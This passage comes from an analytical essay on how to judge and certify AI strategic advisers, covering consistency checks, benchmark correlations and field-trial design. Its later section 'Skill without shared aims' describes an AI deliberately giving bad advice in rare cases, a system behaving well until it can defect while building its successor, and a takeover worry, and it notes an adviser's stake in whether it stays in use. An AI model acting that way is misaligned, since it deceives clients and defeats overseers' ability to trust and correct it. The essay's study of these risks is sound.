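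The researchers also tested plans written by AI. They took ten applications to a European accelerator (a programme that funds and mentors start-ups), five accepted and five rejected. GPT-3.5 read each entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest of a rival plan. After the researchers corrected the grammar and spelling of the entrepreneurs' plans, 250 people with investment experience rated one version of each plan without knowing who had written it. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and the evaluators were five percentage points more likely to recommend accepting them. The whole advantage came from the applications that the accelerator had rejected, while the AI plans scored about the same as the accepted ones.

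The evaluators risked no money, and a plan can impress a reader without working in practice. Their ratings had some connection with real decisions, since they scored plans from entrepreneurs the accelerator accepted about 0.55 standard deviations above plans from those it rejected. But the accelerator's choices were also expert opinions, so this shows only that two groups of experts had similar standards.

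In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had several language models evaluate business models, 60 in each of two studies. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many of them tended to resemble those of human experts. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that the models share with one another or with the experts.

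If the experts are often wrong, agreement with them can even put advisers in the wrong order. Suppose they choose correctly in 60 out of 100 decisions, each between two options:

| Adviser | Correct decisions | Agreements with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the experts | 60 | 100 |
| Copies them except in ten cases they got right | 50 | 90 |
| Copies them except in 20 cases they got wrong | 80 | 80 |
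| Is always right | 100 | 60 |

An evaluator who ranked these advisers by their agreement with experts would put the perfect one last. Agreement is useful for finding a cheap substitute for experts, but every disagreement counts against an adviser, even when the adviser is right.

Experts may do better if they read the adviser's reasons instead of comparing answers. A chess player who would never have found a winning move can often see why it wins once a stronger player shows the continuation. An AI adviser might point out a contract clause that lets a supplier withdraw, and any lawyer could confirm it. But if the argument depends on how a rival government will react to a threat, the experts have only their own judgement to check it against. They might reject a correct prediction because it seems strange, or accept a wrong one because the adviser argues well.

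### The same advice for every company

Comparing an adviser's recommendations to different clients can reveal a weakness that a reader of any single recommendation would miss. Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina asked seven leading language models to choose between two options in each of seven strategic dilemmas, varying the wording and the type of company, from start-ups to conglomerates. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they ran 15,000 simulations.

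The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that almost all the models advised companies to offer something distinctive instead of competing on low costs. They nearly always recommended using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. They also favoured long-term plans, even where a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. The models differed notably on only one dilemma, whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the biases only modestly. When the models could recommend both options, they often did. The researchers call this advice "trendslop" and attribute it to the positive associations of words such as "differentiation" in the business writing that models learn from.

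Uniform advice can be right more often than tailored advice. If distinctive products suit 70% of companies, an adviser who always recommends them is right more often than one who studies each company carefully but is right only 65% of the time. However, the uniform adviser cannot identify the 30% of companies that should compete on cost, and its clients could do equally well by always choosing distinctive products themselves. The experiment measured how much the advice varied, not how often it was right. Human consultants might be just as predictable, but researchers would need to give them the same dilemmas to find out.

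How much seven models' agreement should reassure a client depends on how independent the models are. If seven independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their unanimous advice is about 17 times as likely to be right as wrong (1.5⁷). If all seven repeat one opinion from their training text, the ratio is only 1.5. Giving every company the same advice can also make the advice worse, because a distinctive product is worth less when every rival has been told to make it too.

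*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, a smaller replication, found less uniformity in 240 runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four dilemmas. Both models responded to details about the organisation, and these details could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. This is evidence that models don't ignore context, but it does not show that the reversals improved the advice.

The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary suggests asking a model to make the strongest case for the less fashionable option. This may not always work, because in the replication Claude failed to comply in 75% of runs when told to argue against its usual preference, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o.

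### Consistency checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes a way to find mistakes without knowing the right answers. A forecaster's probabilities must obey certain rules, however skilled she is. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to one, and a war cannot be more likely to begin by 2028 than by 2030. The researchers found violations in several kinds of AI system. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

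The same method can test strategic advice. Suppose a board is considering whether to enter a new market and asks an AI adviser four questions in separate conversations, so that it cannot adjust one answer to fit another:

| Question | Adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| If we enter, will our main rival cut its prices? | 60% |
| If we enter and the rival cuts its prices, will we succeed? | 20% |
| If we enter and the rival does not cut its prices, will we succeed? | 70% |
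| If we enter, will we succeed? | 55% |

The first three answers imply a 40% chance of success (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7), but the fourth was 55%, so the adviser cannot be right about all four. If entry costs $10 million and success returns $20 million, entering gains $1 million on average at a 55% chance of success and loses $2 million at 40%. The advice therefore depends on whether the board asks for the chance of success directly or calculates it from the rival's likely response, and the board can discover this before spending anything.

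Evaluators can also change a detail that should not matter and see whether the recommendation changes. The Profit Elevator, a business newsletter, reports that in the study by Romasanta and colleagues, reversing the order of the options changed some of the advice but not the overall pattern. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, researchers had GPT evaluate identical start-up pitches 26,000 times, varying only the founder's name. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. The name did influence the rankings, however, because GPT ranked these founders last less often, though they were no more likely to win.

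A test that changes one detail to look for bias in the advice works only if that detail is irrelevant. In *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, Choi gave models scenarios drawn from Tesla's history, and their choices changed when the scenarios named the company. The change could reflect a bias towards a famous brand, but the name also gives a model legitimate information about Tesla's factories and finances, and may lead it to recall what Tesla did next.

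A perfect adviser would pass every valid check, but passing is not enough to show that an adviser is good. In the market-entry example, one adviser could become consistent by lowering the last answer to 40%, and another by lowering the first answer to 30%, since 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 55%. The first would then advise against entering and the second in favour. An adviser that treated every uncertain event as an independent coin toss would also be consistent, without using any information about the market.

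An adviser that fails a consistency check has given at least one wrong answer, but this does not prove that it is worse than human advisers, who also contradict themselves. A chess program can misjudge a few positions and still beat every human. A fair comparison would put the same questions to both.

Consistency may still be a useful early sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the events had resolved. That relationship could weaken if developers trained their systems to pass the checks, because a program can adjust probabilities until they add up without any new information about the events.

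### Asking a later AI to grade today's advice

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, has proposed judging advice by predicting how future AI systems will grade it. For example, an AI or human adviser recommends a strategy today, and the parties agree that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator of that time will grade it on a numerical scale. Meanwhile, forecasters predict the grade. A board choosing between two plans could take the one with the higher predicted grade. The parties could also wait until an AI system meets an agreed standard of trustworthiness, instead of fixing a date.

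A later AI can grade even the plans that the board rejected, so every forecast would eventually be scored, unlike in a decision market. Forecasters would then have much less reason to misrepresent one plan to steer the board towards another.

A later AI grading the advice would still see the results of only one plan. It might understand markets or foreign governments much better than anyone does now, and it could study documents that are secret today. But it would have to grade a rejected plan using its own estimate of what would have happened, and nobody could check that estimate against a result.

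The parties would also need to decide whether the grade measures how well the plan turned out, which includes luck, or how good the plan was given what people knew at the time. The second option requires the grader to ignore ten years of later events, which is hard for both people and current language models. The adviser could help by storing the plan, the reasons for it and the available evidence in a sealed file, but the grader's training data could still include the result.

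A proper scoring rule would reward the forecasters for predicting the grade, whether or not the grade is right. Suppose a bold plan deserves 70 out of 100 and a cautious one deserves 65, but the later AI overrates caution by 10 points. Forecasters who expect this will predict 70 for the bold plan and 75 for the cautious one, and the board will choose the worse plan. Better forecasting would not help, because the error is in the grade. Advisers would have a similar incentive to recommend whatever they expected the later AI to grade highly.

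Forecasters would also have to wait ten years for a score, and many would put little effort into questions that paid so late. Organisers could test part of the idea sooner by having forecasters predict the grades that next year's models will give this year's advice. Within a year, the organisers would learn how predictable the grades are, but not how accurate they are.

The hardest problem is choosing a grader whose strategic judgement people have reason to trust. Neither popularity nor agreement with human experts would be enough. A business simulation could provide a partial test. The grader would read a simulated company's records up to the day of a decision and grade the options without seeing any results. An evaluator would then compare its grades with each option's average result over many runs. A grader that did badly would be a poor choice for judging real strategies, but doing well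 would show skill only in markets that follow the simulator's rules.

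## Whether combined evidence could certify an AI strategist

Anyone who relies on an AI system to give strategic advice, or to grade it, needs a reason to trust judgements that nobody can check. Certification means having enough evidence of skill to justify that trust. No single test can provide it, but several together might. The argument would go like this:

1. The system does better than the best available people on every test that evaluators can score.
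2. Those tests depend on the same skill as good strategic advice.
3. The system will use that skill in the same way, and for its client's goals, when nobody can score the advice.
4. Its unscored advice therefore deserves more trust than theirs.

No AI system has yet won on every test. By late 2026 the best ones forecast public events about as well as the best people, and specialised programs had beaten Stratego champions. But in the *Business Arena* simulation, a strategy the researchers wrote earned more than twice the best model's average, and no field trial has compared AI advisers with the best human ones. AI systems may win all these contests within a few years, which raises the question of what that would prove.

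### Whether the tests share a skill

If forecasting, simulations and real advice depend on one skill, models that rank high on one test should rank high on the others. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models read reports on a simulated city, strategy game or epidemic and forecast what would happen next. It ran each simulation forward 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on several kinds of prediction in the strategy game Freeciv. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play computer-generated betting games against one another, then tried ten models on six new games, including a market and a negotiation.

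| Tests compared | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench-Sim and FutureEval (Metaculus's leaderboard) | 18 | 0.90 |
| ForecastBench-Sim and Prophet Arena (prediction-market questions) | 9 | 0.86 |
| ForecastBench-Sim and ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 |
| CivWorldBench and real forecasting leaderboards | 4 to 6 each | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Betting games and six new games | 10 | 0.95 |
| Kickstarter contest and Humanity's Last Exam | 19 | 0.57 |

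The Kickstarter figure comes from a regression by Csaszar and colleagues. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions, accounted for 32% of the variation in how well models ranked the ventures. A test of academic knowledge accounted for only 4%, and a programming test for 9%. The researchers infer that foresight depends more on reasoning across fields than on recalling facts. The regression covered only 19 models, several from the same family, so the true correlation between Humanity's Last Exam scores and ranking performance could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.81.

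The low figure for ForecastBench is just as uncertain. An earlier version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 across 30 models, using its shortest-range questions and ForecastBench's dataset questions.

Tests can also agree simply because newer models are better at almost everything. A partial correlation estimates how closely tests A and B would agree among models of equal general ability, G:

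r(AB given G) = (r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG)) / √[(1 − r(AG)²)(1 − r(BG)²)]

ForecastBench-Sim scores correlate at 0.86 with an index of general AI capability, and FutureEval scores correlate with it at 0.89. The two tests correlate with each other at 0.90, so the formula for partial correlation gives about 0.58 between them after controlling for general capability. Lee and colleagues got 0.59 using only the models with both scores, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.88. The corresponding figures were 0.67 for Prophet Arena and −0.25 for ForecastBench, and those intervals also include zero.

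This matters most when a developer trains a model specifically to forecast. If general ability explains why the tests agree, such training could raise the model's forecasting score without making it a better strategist.

The evidence for a shared skill is stronger in games. Shadarevian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 after allowing for scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two answers. But the same software produced all the games, each game had only two players, and the models remembered nothing from one deal to the next. Models that reasoned more about their opponents did not win more, though such reasoning is a large part of diplomacy.

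Of these studies, only *CivWorldBench* compared test scores with the usefulness of advice. A fixed AI player revised its plans in Freeciv with help from one of four models. The researchers ran each plan four times for 20 turns and compared the player's score with its score after reviewing its own plan. The percentages in the table show how far each adviser got from a minimum score towards an estimated ceiling.

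| Adviser | Forecasting | Inferring hidden facts | Predicting effects of changes | Points gained from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 26% | 19% | +1.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% | 20% | 38% | +1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24% | 12% | 20% | +0.19 |
| Kimi K3 | 37% | 3% | 27% | −0.66 |

The best forecaster gave the least useful advice. Ranking the advisers by usefulness gives the same order as ranking them by how well they inferred hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is. Four advisers would match a given order by luck one time in 24, and at least one of the three columns would match about one time in eight. The match is weak evidence about which skill matters, but the study gives no reason to choose an adviser by its forecasting rank.

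### Measuring transfer directly

A better study would test the same advisers in a forecasting contest, several simulations and a field trial. It should include human advisers because the correlations above compare AI models only with one another. A test that ranks models correctly could still underrate people, who read more slowly but may know things that no briefing contains.

The field trial would be the expensive part, because it would need many firms to keep chance from hiding a real link between advisers' test scores and their clients' results. Suppose there are 12 advisers whose clients' true success rates vary around 55%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points and a true correlation of 0.7 with the advisers' test scores. With 300 firms per adviser, luck adds a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The expected correlation then falls to about 0.5, below the roughly 0.58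 needed for statistical significance by the usual standard with 12 advisers. Using 1,200 firms per adviser, or 14,400 in total, would raise the expected correlation to about 0.63.

### The advantages of a fixed model

An evaluator can keep a model unchanged, copy it and ask it thousands of questions in a day. A person would take decades to make the 153 scored decisions needed to demonstrate a 60% success rate, but a model can make 153 forecasts in an afternoon, and the evaluator can score them as soon as the events resolve.

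The evaluator can also rerun the model with one fact changed, which is impossible with a minister who has already read the briefing. In the comments on his essay *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen suggests giving an AI forecaster a news article that announces a major crisis and asking for its new probability of some other event. Such a test shows which facts the advice depends on, but not whether it should depend on them.

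Forecasts about the same period are affected by the same surprises, so asking more questions may add little evidence. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, the forecasts provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand forecasts are equivalent to about 20 independent ones, and so are ten thousand. A model's record therefore needs to cover many different periods, which takes time however many copies of the model are running.

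Gooen's essay argues more generally that developers could build trustworthy AI systems for strategic analysis with existing technology. He would test them on forecasts, on strategy-heavy games such as Civilization, and on predicting what particular experts would conclude after deliberation. He would also check their arguments for consistency and compare the answers of models of different sizes. He cites AI's progress at writing simple, maintainable code, which is hard to verify, against the view that AI improves only at tasks with clear right answers. But programmers can read the code and find out within months whether it is easy to maintain, while mistakes in strategy can't be found and corrected that quickly.

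He also points out that human thinkers are just as hard to verify. By his estimate, most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and organisations promote them for many other skills. Few human advisers could pass the tests proposed for AI, which is a good reason not to prefer them by default. The case for relying on AI is weaker, because people's trust in human strategists may itself be a mistake.

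Gooen expects better strategy to bring modest benefits. He suggests that a 20% improvement in an organisation's strategy might raise profit by only 0.5%. If he is right, field evidence will be very hard to get. A trial would need about 500,000 firms in each group to detect such a gain, assuming the standard deviation of profits equals average profit.

### Tests that miss the same thing

Different tests can make up for one another's weaknesses. In a replay of past decisions, a model may remember what happened, a problem that questions about future events avoid. Similarly, a field trial does not depend on a simulator's rules. Suppose a skilled system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests and an unskilled one has a 20% chance. If the results are independent, the skilled system is 4⁴ = 256 times as likely to pass all four.

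Suppose that one unskilled system in ten has some other ability, such as writing persuasive plans or calculating quickly, that lets it do as well on all four tests as a skilled system. The ratio then falls from 256 to just under 10, and a hundred more tests with the same weakness would not raise it above 10. The strength of the combined evidence is therefore limited by how likely the tests are to share a weakness, which their scores cannot show.

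AI models share some errors. Lee and colleagues asked models for a level that the outcome should exceed no more than 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time on average. The researchers then tried 28 models on American measles records from before 1963. Twenty weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' level 82% of the time, and every model's level was too low. The choice of cases may explain part of that gap, because the researchers selected large outbreaks and started the forecasts before the peak. Even so, an adviser that underestimates how far things can grow could be dangerously wrong about an epidemic or an arms race. The Freeciv simulation exposed an error that comparing the models with one another would have missed, which is another reason to use several kinds of test.

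### Why a certificate might not last

A good test score can become uninformative once developers train models for the test. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters on simulated worlds, because new worlds can supply endless questions with known answers. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the improvement would transfer to real forecasting. If developers trained models this way, the correlations in the first table might no longer hold.

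Applying a model's track record to a new version assumes that the new version performs at least as well. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes a study in which Allen and McDonald tested language models in a business simulation. The models had improved impressively overall, but the most advanced ones had become worse at managing strategic uncertainty. Evaluators can't simply retest a new version on old forecasting questions, because its training data may contain the answers. A client could keep using the certified version, but that version's knowledge would gradually go out of date.

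The same model can perform differently with new instructions. When Lee and colleagues varied their prompts and the information in their reports, one model moved 13 places in a ranking of 24. A certificate would therefore have to cover a particular model with particular instructions and tools.

An adviser's success can also create a problem, because many organisations may adopt it and then make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 banks face the same risk and each has a different adviser, who independently misjudges it 5% of the time. About five banks will make the mistake, and there is almost no chance that 20 will. If all 100 banks use copies of one model, there is a 5% chance that every bank makes it. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

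Using several models may not help much. In the Kickstarter contest, rankings by different versions of GPT-5, except the smallest, had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another. The human experts agreed with one another much less. Combining the rankings of all 20 models was less accurate than using the best model alone.

Advice that many people follow also changes the conditions that made it good. Suppose the firms in a market split $12 million a year in revenue equally, and each spends $2 million a year to compete. A single firm would make a profit of $10 million a year, but eight firms would lose $0.5 million each. An adviser tested while it had few clients could earn an excellent record by recommending entry, then lose money for later clients with the same recommendation. *Can AI Do Strategy?* describes a related model by Neshenko and Ryall, in which competing AI systems that learn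 from feedback may settle into a pattern where innovation stops.

### Skill without shared aims

An adviser can be highly skilled and still pursue goals other than its client's. Redwood Research treats an AI system's capability and its alignment, meaning whether its aims are the intended ones, as separate things to test. A record of good results is poor evidence of alignment. Suppose an AI adviser is right 70% of the time when it tries, and the best people are right 60% of the time. If the AI deliberately gave bad advice in 2% of cases, it would still be right 68.6% of the time, and those 2% could be the most important cases.

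A system might also behave well only until it gains real responsibility. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* discusses an AI researcher that decides to carry out six-month tasks safely but defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Its record would be perfect until then. The paper suggests that people might be able to detect the thought of defecting, or that a varied group of AI systems could catch one another's failures. If either method works, it would provide evidence about a system's aims that no test of strategic skill can.

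One reader of Gooen's essay worried that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI system needs before it can take over the world, and preferred more passive systems that check knowledge. Gooen expects strategic ability to improve gradually and thinks developers can restrict strategic systems to being tools with little power of their own. Even then, a system could influence events through a client who always took its advice.

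### Frequent decisions and one-off decisions

*Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. The essay distinguishes how demanding a task is from how much freedom an organisation will give a machine to do it. Extending a sales trend takes easier reasoning than inventing a new kind of business, but an organisation may delegate a harder task before an easier one if it can verify the results better. The essay cites share trading as a precedent, where firms quickly handed decisions to machines once an accepted measure showed that the machines did better.

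It expects delegation to depend on four conditions, which different decisions meet to very different degrees:

| Condition | Setting prices in a chain of shops | Choosing start-ups to fund | Going to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, reliable feedback | Yes, every week | Yes, but after several years | No |
| Limited or reversible losses | Yes | Yes, if each investment is small | No |
| A goal that people can state and measure | Mostly | Mostly | Often disputed |
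| Someone clearly responsible | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often too late to matter |

The prediction is plausible for formal authority, though informal reliance on AI may spread faster. At the essay's lower levels of delegation, AI gathers information or recommends options and a person still decides, so much less verification is needed. But a cabinet that accepted nearly every recommendation would in practice have delegated its decisions without the evidence the essay requires.

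For frequent decisions, certification can use ordinary statistical methods. A chain with 2,000 shops could let an AI system set prices in half of them, chosen at random, and compare their profits with those of the rest. If the shops competed with one another, the company would need to randomise whole towns instead. The certificate would cover that kind of pricing decision, and the company could withdraw it if the advantage disappeared. Most of the problems above would still arise, but the company would have a good chance of noticing them before they did serious damage.

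There is no large class of decisions similar to going to war that an evaluator could sample. An AI system might have made thousands of accurate forecasts and hundreds of successful business recommendations, but a government would still have to assume that the same skill applied to this war. Babichenko's theorems show that even an endless record of choices and recommendations may not be enough to identify the better adviser. An AI that graded the advice later would have the same trouble, because it could not observe the outcome of the option not taken. A safety case of the kind Matlin demands for wargames could make explicit the assumption that the system's skill carries over to war, but could not test it.

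Deciding how fast to develop AI is harder still. Nobody has made the decision before under comparable conditions, people disagree about the goal, and some of the possible losses are permanent. The adviser may also have an interest in the answer, since its developer could gain or lose a great deal and the decision could affect whether it stays in use. A government could still ask it for forecasts that resolve within months, options that officials had missed, and facts that they could check. Officials would have some evidence about the quality of each, but they would have to choose the pace themselves.
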